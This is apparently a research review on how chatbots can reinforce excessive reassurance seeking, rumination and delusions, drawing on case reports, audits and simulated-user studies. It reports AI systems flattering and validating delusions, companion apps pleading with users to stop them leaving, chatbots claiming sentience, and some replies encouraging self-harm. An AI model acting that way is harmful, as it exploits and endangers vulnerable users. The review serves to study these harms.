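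Reassurance from chatbots was not one of the study's five themes, perhaps because the interviews took place in 2024 and were mostly about other technology. Participants did mention reassurance from therapists, and one found it very reassuring during a flare-up to hear from an expert that their thoughts didn't mean they were insane. Mokhtar and colleagues point out that OCD itself may have affected how much participants valued this reassurance.

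Even planning exposure exercises with a chatbot can become a way to seek reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues contrast a patient who refines a list of exposure exercises once with a patient who keeps revising it until it feels "just right". They suggest asking how the person knew when to stop, because someone using a chatbot as a tool stops when the task is finished, while someone seeking reassurance stops when they reach a certain feeling. Zaboski and colleagues also warn therapists against banning chatbots, since a patient who can no longer draft an email has only swapped one difficulty for another.

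### Two assistants over five evenings

An example with invented scores shows why the better reply can look worse. Suppose the man asks about his colleague on five evenings. Each time, he rates his anxiety from 0 to 10 just before he asks and again ten minutes after the reply. Assistant A answers every time. Assistant B answers fully on the first evening. After that, it kindly points out that he has asked before and that nothing has changed, and it doesn't answer again.

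| Evening | A: before asking | A: after the reply | B: before asking | B: after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

On the second evening, the man doesn't get the answer he wanted from Assistant B and feels worse than before he asked. His anxiety after a reply averages 4.2 with Assistant A and 4.8 with Assistant B, so he would probably prefer A if he rated each conversation as it ended. But by the fifth evening, his anxiety before he asks is 8 with A and only 3 with B. Developers who train a model on people's immediate preferences would capture his preference for A but miss this later difference in his anxiety.

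The numbers fall for Assistant B on the assumption that the user sits through the doubt and learns from it. He might instead paste the question into another chatbot, and his numbers would then look like those for Assistant A. He might also feel so rebuffed on the second evening that he tells nobody how anxious he is. Assistant B's wording therefore matters a great deal and needs separate treatment.

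### George Mallon's months of checking

George Mallon, a 46-year-old from Liverpool, turned to ChatGPT while waiting for further tests, after preliminary results from a routine blood test suggested that he might have blood cancer. He estimated that he spent at least 100 hours with the chatbot over ten days because he thought he was dying. Sage Lazzaro told his story in The Atlantic in 2026, in an article available as Heal Security's *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral*.

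The follow-up tests showed that he didn't have cancer, but for months he went on asking ChatGPT about every sensation in his body. He became convinced that he had either a different cancer, multiple sclerosis or ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. These conversations prompted him to see several specialists and have MRI scans of his head, neck and spine. He had come to think of the chatbot as a friend, and at night he would thank it for its help before logging off.

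Mallon eventually found a mental health coach and began taking medication for anxiety. When Lazzaro first spoke to him, he described himself as "seven months sober" from discussing symptoms with ChatGPT. When they spoke again a few months later, he had briefly relapsed.

His first questions were sensible. He had alarming results and days to wait, and he wanted to understand them. But he could learn only so much before the tests came back, and ten hours a day was far more time than that took. After the all-clear, each new sensation gave him a new doubt to ask about.

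Mallon believes the cancer scare and ChatGPT together caused his health anxiety, and he blames the chatbot for keeping it going after the good news. He may be right, but a cancer scare can make anyone watch their body more closely, and nobody knows whether he would have been less anxious using a search engine. Long before chatbots, clinicians used the word "cyberchondria" for health searching that escalates and makes people more anxious. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* calls a causal role for generative AI plausible but not yet established.

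All four therapists Lazzaro interviewed had clients who used chatbots for reassurance. Lisa Levine, a psychologist who treats health anxiety, considers this "even more reinforcing than Googling" because the answers are immediate and personal. Another psychologist, Elliot Kaminetzky, suggested that users could instruct a chatbot to let them ask about each concern only once. Other therapists objected that asking once is still reassurance seeking.

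Lazzaro, who has had health anxiety herself, gave ChatGPT such an instruction and then reported an imaginary pain in her right side. ChatGPT acknowledged the limit and suggested relaxation techniques, but then took her through possible causes from least to most severe, with survival rates. It also let her ask the same thing an hour later. Every reply ended by encouraging her to continue, for instance by offering to make a symptom checklist or a plan for daily check-ins. A daily symptom check is a poor thing to offer someone who has just said that she can't stop checking. This was one journalist's informal test, though, and another model might have kept to the limit.

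### "Do you really care about me?"

The same loop can form around a relationship. Suppose a woman with anxious attachment, who fears being abandoned, asks a chatbot, "Do you really care about me?" It replies warmly that it does, and she feels better. Then she thinks the chatbot would say this to anyone, so she asks whether it really means it.

People also seek repeated reassurance from each other. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, many people doubt that the reassurance they receive is genuine and seek more, which strains the relationship and makes later answers worse. A partner can at least offer other evidence of care, such as coming to the hospital or remembering a difficult anniversary, but a chatbot can only offer more words, the kind of reassurance the user already doubted.

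A person with an avoidant form of insecure attachment may never ask for reassurance. They could be drawn to a chatbot because it needs nothing in return and can't let them down in the way they expect people to. If so, they also miss the chance to have that expectation proved wrong by confiding in a friend and finding that it goes well. This is a reasonable extension of the theory, but Zaboski and colleagues developed it for OCD and related disorders and consider the case strongest there.

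*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the case of "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Her manager introduced her to ChatGPT in 2024 for writing emails to customers. Over the next two years, she began to upload messages from men she was dating and ask whether they were losing interest. After a breakup, she asked whether she and her ex would get back together. She used ChatGPT several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could go days without it when things were settled.

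Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter people, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. It sometimes warned her first that a reply would be hard to read, which made the reply more believable to her. She still asked, "Are you just saying that?" Because she knew about sycophancy, she had a reason to doubt each comforting answer and ask again.

Hailey felt more confident right after using ChatGPT but less confident in her own judgement over time. At university, she could write an essay in a few hours after a night out, but now she stared at a blank screen. When her therapist asked whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence. Armstrong observes that friends would eventually have tired of her questions or noticed that answering didn't help, whereas ChatGPT gave her no stopping point. The report covers one patient and relies on what she told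 her clinician, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. She had doubted herself and sought reassurance from other people long before she used it.

### Companion apps and long goodbyes

Hailey used a general assistant, which companies promote mainly for answering questions and doing tasks. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer an ongoing relationship with an artificial character, who may be a friend or romantic partner. Many of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers gain when users stay longer.

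In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They tested six apps, with 200 conversations on each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at a secret or implied that it would suffer. In a few, it described physically holding the user back.

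The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, sent no manipulative messages when users said goodbye, so companies can evidently build a companion that lets people leave. The companies behind the other five may not have intended the manipulation, since a model trained on fiction and role-play could produce clingy characters without anyone asking for them. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, so it can't show what the companies intended.

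De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After reading "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they averaged 3.6 messages and 98 seconds. The plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" had a smaller effect, with averages of 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

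Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt didn't. In 250 of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite.

The participants were paid volunteers who had talked to the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might well feel guilt. For a person who fears abandonment, "I need you" also gives the reassurance they keep seeking, just as they are about to go and do something else. The experiment didn't measure attachment style, so this remains a guess.

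Companions also tend to match the user's mood. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of companion conversations posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used software to score the emotions in each message. When users were joyful or sad, the companion's next reply tended to be joyful or sad too, and after a user's outburst its replies were more emotional than usual. People bond partly through this kind of matching, which may help explain why a companion can feel so understanding.

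Chu and colleagues say companions both mirror and amplify users' emotions, but their figures support mirroring better. For each one-point rise in a user's sadness score, the companion's score rose by about 0.17 points. For joy, it rose by 0.33 points. Both changes were in the same direction as the user's but much smaller. The data are also strongly biased because people post screenshots that are funny, shocking or touching. A typical screenshot held only five turns, too few to show a user's mood changing over weeks.

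Neither study tested general assistants, so the findings don't show that ChatGPT or Gemini pleads with users who say goodnight. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left ChatGPT out because, unlike companion apps, it isn't marketed as a relationship. The offers at the end of Lazzaro's replies were much milder than pleading. Most people can ignore an unwanted checklist, but a person with health anxiety may find it harder to turn down.

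### When reassurance is what a person needs

Chatbots can still comfort frightened people. Someone who finds a lump and asks whether most lumps are cancer should get an answer. In Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT*, a man with prostate cancer says the chatbot relieved a lot of his anxiety. It told him something he hadn't known, which changed what he did next. His local surgeon had dismissed some workable treatments. ChatGPT suggested that he also consult a radiation oncologist and directed him to a well-regarded cancer centre, whose doctors have treated him since.

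A first answer can give a person new information, but the tenth answer to the same question usually can't. The assistant can check whether anything has changed since it last answered. A new symptom or test result makes it a new question, even if the topic is the same, and a person who didn't understand the first explanation should get a clearer one. If nothing has changed and the person understood the answer, repeating it gives them relief but no new information.

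Bluntly refusing to reassure someone also has drawbacks. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) say that withholding reassurance can provoke strong reactions, and compare it to turning off the water when someone washes compulsively. They distinguish seeking reassurance, to feel more certain of being safe from harm, from seeking support, to get help coping with distress. "Are you sure it isn't cancer?" asks for reassurance, while "I'm frightened and I have to get through tonight" asks for support. A chatbot can offer support as often as the user asks for it without reopening the question of cancer.

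Some people may not recognise support as something they can ask for. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, and those with health anxiety didn't report seeking support. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that a chatbot may have to offer support to someone who has only asked for certainty.

The assistant also has to recognise when a question is a repeat, which is harder for a chatbot than for a sister. People with health anxiety get ill too, so an assistant that treats every new pain as the old worry will eventually miss something serious. Treating an old worry as new is an easier mistake to make. If the man with the colleague opens a new chat every night with the memory feature turned off, he can get a kind, sensible first answer thirty times in a month.

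## How do a user and a chatbot strengthen a harmful belief?

The man who asks about his colleague gets roughly the same answer every night. In other conversations the answers change, because each reply builds on the user's last message and the user builds on the reply. A belief can become much stronger this way without any new evidence.

### From "I ruin everything" to a shared account

Suppose a woman with depression forgets a close friend's birthday and writes to a chatbot, "I ruin everything." The chatbot replies that she sounds worn out by feeling that she spoils whatever she cares about. This is mirroring, and a good listener might say something similar. She feels understood, so she adds that she lost a job last year and her last relationship ended badly. The chatbot answers that after so much loss, it makes sense that she sees herself this way. Her sadness makes sense, but the reply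 also validates her belief that she ruins everything. The chatbot then suggests that the three events may belong to a pattern of self-sabotage.

She had never used that phrase. The birthday, the job and the relationship may have nothing in common except that she thought of them on the same bad evening. But if the chatbot's memory feature saves a note that she struggles with self-sabotage, the chatbot can bring it up two weeks later, when she mentions handing in a report late. By then it looks like something an outside observer has noticed about her. The events she picked and the explanation the chatbot supplied now seem to confirm each other.

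Rumination is going over the same painful thoughts repeatedly without reaching a decision or relief, and co-rumination is doing this with someone else. People co-ruminate with friends too, but a friend also knows things the woman hasn't mentioned, such as the birthdays she remembered. The chatbot has only what she has typed, and people who are depressed tend to recall their failures more readily than their successes. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) raises the same concern about the stories people tell about themselves, which may drift away from reality when a chatbot designed for smooth conversation doesn't challenge them enough.

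*MHSafeEval* (2026), a scheme for testing AI counsellors, lists four ways they can contribute to blame. A counsellor can accuse the user directly, introduce a blaming explanation, reinforce blame that the user has already expressed, or leave it uncorrected. The remark about self-sabotage introduces a blaming explanation, even if it is kindly phrased. Leaving blame uncorrected is harder to judge, because a chatbot that disputed every harsh thing the woman said about herself would be exhausting, and she might reasonably conclude that it wasn't listening.

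"Sycophancy" is a loose word for what happened to her. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that people use it for validating a belief, elaborating on it, being effusive and mirroring emotions. Elaboration probably did the most harm here, because it gave her another reason to believe what she already believed. But mirroring may have made her trust the chatbot first. The same review suggests that feeling understood can itself lead people to trust a chatbot, whatever it is validating.

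*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes an extreme example in which the patient was simulated by a language model told to play a person with a given difficulty. The patient compared depression to a "flooded mine", and the AI therapist took up the metaphor, debating the mechanics of swimming and the layout of the tunnel shafts. The exchange led to the conclusion that the patient was strapped into a device fuelled by their own life, and later to a confirmation that they were worthless. A human therapist might also have used the metaphor, but would probably have soon asked how the patient was sleeping.

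A language model playing a patient may follow a metaphor much further than a depressed person would. The transcript shows that a chatbot can co-ruminate, but not how often this happens to real users. Reports about real people also provide limited evidence. The cases of depression listed in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) come from press and family accounts. They include a 17-year-old in Texas who developed severe anxiety and depression for the first time while using Character.AI, and a 28-year-old caregiver who became deeply attached to "Ani", a companion character in the chatbot Grok. It is impossible to tell from such accounts how much of the harm came from the chatbot and how much from other problems. Researchers have much better evidence on delusions, including complete transcripts and hospital records.

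### Grand and frightening beliefs

Reported cases of delusions often follow a similar course. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the user starts with practical tasks, moves on to more personal questions and then enters a loop in which the chatbot's agreement strengthens the belief. The case of Allan Brooks, who went from discussing recipes to discussing a theory of numbers that change over time, fits this description well. The case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021, fits it in part. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) recounts that his Replika "girlfriend" had told him his plan was "very wise".

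In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed explanation of the loop. They argue that the risk comes from how human biases and chatbot tendencies interact, so studying either one alone will miss it.

People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and reason towards conclusions they want or find comfortable (motivated reasoning). They also prefer the company of those who think as they do, and they readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that have none. The chatbot is sycophantic, sounds fluent and confident, and can role-play, adapting its character to whatever the conversation seems to call for. Many chatbots also encourage a bond, for example by expressing affection or prolonging the conversation.

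Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him, and he sees the same white van outside twice in a week. He asks a chatbot about it, and it agrees that this is unusual. He takes the reply as a knowledgeable, impartial second opinion, although it rests entirely on his own description. His next message begins, "Now that they're using the van". The chatbot builds on that premise and suggests that he keep a log of number plates. Vans are common, so he soon logs several others. Dohnány and colleagues call this a "single-person echo chamber", in which a user's own interpretations come back to them distorted and more persuasive.

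An emotional bond may make people less sceptical, but it isn't always necessary. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. The man with the van may simply think the chatbot is usually right, without ever thinking of it as a friend.

Some people are likely to be more vulnerable than others. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs from very little evidence. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so have fewer conversations with people who might question a harmful belief. Isolated people also tend to use chatbots more. Two of the paper's co-authors report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at UK clinics.

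Dohnány and colleagues tested whether a user and a chatbot could influence each other's paranoia by having two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One played a user with some degree of paranoia. The other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted ten turns and opened with the user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. A separate copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid next message from the user, with a coefficient of 0.37. The user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger, at 0.45. Both links held after the researchers accounted for how paranoid each speaker had already been.

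This shows that the loop can occur, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the "user" was a language model with the same tendency to continue whatever came before. A real employee might have gone to lunch with the team the next day and forgotten the worry. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that much of their proposal is speculative and that nobody knows how common the loop is.

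### A toy model of conviction

A toy model with invented numbers can show why outside contact matters so much. Let *u* be the user's conviction, from 0 (certain the belief is false) to 1 (certain it's true). On each turn, the chatbot expresses the belief a little more strongly than the user did, at *u* + *s*, where *s* is the overshoot. The user then moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the chatbot's position, where *k* stands for trust. The chatbot therefore raises conviction by *ks* on each turn.

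Friends, facts and second thoughts pull the other way. Call the level of conviction that these outside checks support *e*, and the strength of their pull *m*. The pull is stronger when conviction is further from *e*, so:

change in *u* per turn = *ks* − *m*(*u* − *e*)

Suppose *u* starts at 0.3, *k* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. With no outside checks, conviction rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per turn and reaches certainty after 0.7/0.02 = 35 turns. Now suppose outside checks support a conviction of only 0.1 and pull the user toward it with a strength of 0.05. Conviction stops rising when the two forces balance, at 0.1 + 0.02/0.05 = 0.5. The user ends up unsure instead of certain, although the chatbot behaves the same way in both cases.

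The table varies the overshoot and the outside checks while keeping *k* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.1.

| Overshoot (*s*) | Outside checks (*m*) | What happens to a conviction of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | Reaches 1 in 35 turns |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | Reaches 1 in 103 turns |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | Rises and settles at 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Stays at 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | Stays at 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.05 | Falls towards 0.1 |

If outside checks fall from 0.05 to 0.02, a belief that would level off at 0.5 rises to certainty instead. A person could make that change without noticing, by cancelling a few plans to spend more time in the conversation. In the rows with no overshoot, the chatbot only mirrors the user's belief. It doesn't strengthen the belief, but if it also replaces the people who would have questioned it, nothing makes the belief fade. This may be closer to what happens in depression, where a belief like "I ruin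 everything" can do harm for months without becoming more extreme.

Nobody has measured *k*, *s* or *m* in a real person, so the 35 turns aren't a forecast. The model also keeps trust constant, although a user who feels understood may trust the chatbot more each week. And it leaves out chatbots that doubt the belief more than the user does. With such a chatbot, *s* would be negative, and the conversation would weaken the belief for as long as the user trusted the chatbot.

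### Transcripts from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest close study of real conversations. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Some participants answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, the support organisation that Brooks now works for. Relatives supplied some of the transcripts. One participant had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

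The researchers read samples of the transcripts and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user endorses a delusion" or "the chatbot claims to have feelings". Since they couldn't label nearly 400,000 messages by hand, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash do it. They then checked 560 of its judgements against their own. It agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, though agreement varied a lot between codes. Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones.

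Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the transcripts contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. Chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little and then told them how important it was, which is the overshoot in the toy model.

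Affection and claims of sentience tended to appear together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

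The chatbots responded inconsistently to messages about suicide or self-harm. They discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven of the 69 messages.

The researchers chose these cases because they were severe. They left out transcripts that showed no sign of delusions, so the 15.5% describes people already known to have had delusions and can't be applied to chatbot users in general. The most common kinds of sycophancy included summarising what the user had just said, which accounted for 36.3% of chatbot messages, but chatbots and therapists do this routinely. The study had no comparison group of people who came to no harm, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 70% was unusual.

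The link between romance and long conversations is also ambiguous. A declaration of love might keep someone talking, but someone already infatuated will both write romantic messages and stay longer. About four in five of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model Brooks used. The researchers found sycophancy and delusions in GPT-5 chats too, but had too little data on GPT-5 to compare the two models.

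### Which speaker keeps the delusion going?

A user's delusion might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by analysing the order of 390,447 messages in the same 19 people's chats. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. The chatbots' share may be higher partly because their messages were longer, which left more room for a delusional claim.

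The researchers built a statistical model that uses all the earlier messages in a conversation to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. Earlier messages can influence later ones along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's own messages to their later ones, and from the chatbot's own messages to its later ones. Each path has a strength and a half-life, the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half. When the researchers removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model, it predicted the conversations significantly less well, which counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed their users.

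A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, with a coefficient of 5.68, but a half-life of only 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user started much lower, at 1.25, but had a half-life of 0.81 turns, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns. Although the effect of any single message faded quickly, the influence lasted because delusional messages came close together and their effects added up. Once the chatbot's accumulated influence on a user had risen, it tended to stay high for about nine of the user's messages, compared with about four of the chatbot's messages for the user's influence on the chatbot.

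The chatbot's earlier messages had the greatest influence on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion, and the effect could persist for 17 messages. Besides sycophancy, which public discussion usually blames, a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Consistency is usually useful, and developers have been working to increase it, but in these conversations it probably made errors harder to correct. Starting a new chat should help, unless the memory feature brings the old conclusion back.

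Mehta and colleagues are careful about causation. Because causes come before effects, they test whether the chatbot's past messages improve predictions of what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own past messages predict. An improvement is evidence of influence but not proof, because something outside the transcript could be driving both. Suppose a user is becoming manic and sleeping three hours a night. Their messages will grow more grandiose over the week, and the chatbot's will follow. The chatbot's messages may then help predict the user's because both reflect the worsening mania. The topic of conversation could have a similar effect, since a user and a chatbot discussing a secret discovery will both keep mentioning it.

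Imperfect labels add to the uncertainty, since human raters agreed only 67% of the time when the automated system marked a user's message as delusional. The study also modelled what happened after the chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not after it refused or corrected one. Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails to change it, so these users might not have recovered even if the chatbot had disagreed.

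Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would settle much of this, but it would be unethical.

### An experiment on simulated users

Researchers can run that experiment on simulated users. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) used posts from 1,166 people who had written at least 100 times in Reddit forums about paranoia, hearing voices, feeling unreal and similar experiences. It matched these people with 18,596 others who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering and had never taken part in the mental health forums. To simulate each user, a language model read five of the person's posts, then imitated their style in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B.

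The researchers trained a classifier to give each message a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, based on how closely its language resembled posts from the first set of forums.

| Chatbot | Average score, delusion-related group | Change per turn | Average score, comparison group | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
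| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

Scores rose in the first group with all three chatbots and fell in the comparison group. The steepest rise was in language that questioned whether reality was genuine. A chatbot might reply to such a message that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories. This is true, and harmless in a seminar, but someone who fears that their family isn't real could hear it as confirmation.

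The rising score alone isn't strong evidence that the chatbots caused the rise. A model imitating a frightened person, based on five frightened posts, may produce increasingly frightened messages in any long conversation. Shimgekar and colleagues got a more informative result when they gave the chatbot the user's current DelusionScore before each reply. The simulated users were built the same way, but their scores now fell, by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5. The chatbots replied more cautiously and elaborated less on the users' premises. Since the researchers changed nothing else, the difference shows that a chatbot's replies can alter the direction of a simulated conversation.

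These results are limited evidence about real people. The score measures language and doesn't directly measure belief or distress, so changing the subject would lower it even if the user remained just as convinced. The forums also covered depersonalisation, in which people feel detached or unreal but usually know that this is only a feeling, and maladaptive daydreaming, neither of which is a delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues describe the conversations as stress tests and make no clinical claims.

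### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers often call these episodes "AI psychosis". The term isn't a formal diagnosis, and Hudon (2026), in *Reports of 'AI psychosis' are emerging in patients*, treats it as shorthand. In a Wired article quoted in ADS-L's *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, considers the term misleading even as shorthand and prefers "AI delusional disorder". Most of the reported cases involve delusions, whereas psychosis can also include hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Moore and colleagues chose "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

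Nielsen and Osler object that the label "AI psychosis" covers too much. They quote one definition that includes any adverse psychological symptoms that appear or worsen after intense use of generative AI. By that definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps badly after using a chatbot has AI psychosis, even though they haven't lost touch with reality. The paper with the flooded mine also uses the term broadly, applying it to a conversation with a patient who was describing depression.

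The subject of a delusion is also little help in identifying the illness behind it. A person may believe that the neighbours are spying on them because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and these need different treatment. The same is true of a belief that a chatbot is alive. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time, but this doesn't by itself show that the technology caused them. For example, an 1810 account described James Tilly Matthews's conviction that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

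John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, accepts the history but thinks chatbots differ from television. He says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but a chatbot really is talking to them and may also be agreeing with them.

Torous had expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. He thinks chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it, and warns that press accounts may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or weeks without proper sleep. Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots could readily cause psychosis by themselves, there should already be many more cases, given how many people use them. They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that some people use them so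 intensely because they are already unwell.

The absence of such a wave is good evidence against a common effect, but it can't exclude a rare one. If chatbots caused psychosis in one user in 100,000 each year, a city with 300,000 users would have three cases a year, spread over several hospitals. Worldwide, with 900 million users, there would be 9,000. Clinicians' impressions also differ. The Wired article quotes Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, who had counted a dozen severe cases by September 2025.

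Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made a more systematic count by searching hospital records for terms such as "ChatGPT". *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 73 patients with psychosis had notes that mentioned AI in a relevant way. Of these, 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use, 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. The medical center had treated 215,712 mental health patients over the period, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), so the 28 cases linked to chatbot use amounted to 0.013% of them.

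The Vanderbilt team sorted the cases using four roles that Torous and his colleagues had proposed. A chatbot can be a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author that helps develop a story and encourages risky action, or merely the object of the delusion. The team judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 64% of cases, an object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. This broadly supports Torous, but 61% of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, so many had no earlier episode for a chatbot to revive. A chatbot will always supply an answer, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are new and confusing.

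The count of 28 is probably too low, because a search of the notes finds only patients whose clinicians asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. The study covered a single medical center, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system. Twenty-four of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the theory that its sycophancy did harm. But chatbot use also grew rapidly after that date, which would have led to more cases even if the model had been no worse.

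Individual cases show why the catalyst role is hard to establish. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. Her case is a counterexample to the claim that these patients have always been ill before, but it can't show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot, because psychotic disorders often begin in a person's twenties. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his thirties whose mania had a more obvious cause, drug use. Even if the chatbot didn't start his illness, it appeared to reinforce his delusions and it contradicted medical advice, both of which can make an illness more dangerous.

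Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements to strengthen a harmful belief. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, and it is compatible with the loop Dohnány and colleagues describe. Nielsen and Osler object to Dohnány and colleagues' comparison with *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce, because it implies that the chatbot is psychotic too. Dohnány and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and say they use words such as "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand for the role a chatbot is playing.

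The name also has practical effects. A person who has fallen in love with a chatbot may hide it from their doctor if they expect to hear the word "psychosis". Nielsen and Osler point out that such attachment is a predictable response to a product designed to encourage it. But they also see a reason to keep the term. It attracts attention, and public anger is one of the few ways to pressure companies while regulation is weak.

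Torous would have clinicians ask "Is the AI the catalyst here?" instead of "Is this AI psychosis?" Someone who is developing schizophrenia and believes that a chatbot has supernatural powers will probably keep developing it even if the chatbot is taken away. But someone whose illness was under control until an imaginary romance began keeping them up all night may improve a good deal once they start sleeping again.

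## What do tests with simulated users show?

### What a single message misses

Most automated safety tests send a chatbot one message from a fixed list and score the reply. These tests are quick and easy to repeat, and they catch a chatbot that replies dangerously to the first message. But they would miss the problem in the case of the man who asks about his colleague every night, because no single reply is at fault.

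A chatbot may also answer the same message differently late in a conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts and had other models write the next reply. The replies failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases when the models were given up to 20 messages of history, and in 41.1% when they were given another 350 earlier messages. Some of the difference may be because only long conversations have that many messages. Single-message tests include no history, so they probably show chatbots at their safest.

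Fixed lists of test messages also become less useful over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that developers can train a model on the messages, which makes a good score much less meaningful. Human testers can hold long, varied conversations instead, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have turned to simulated users.

### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

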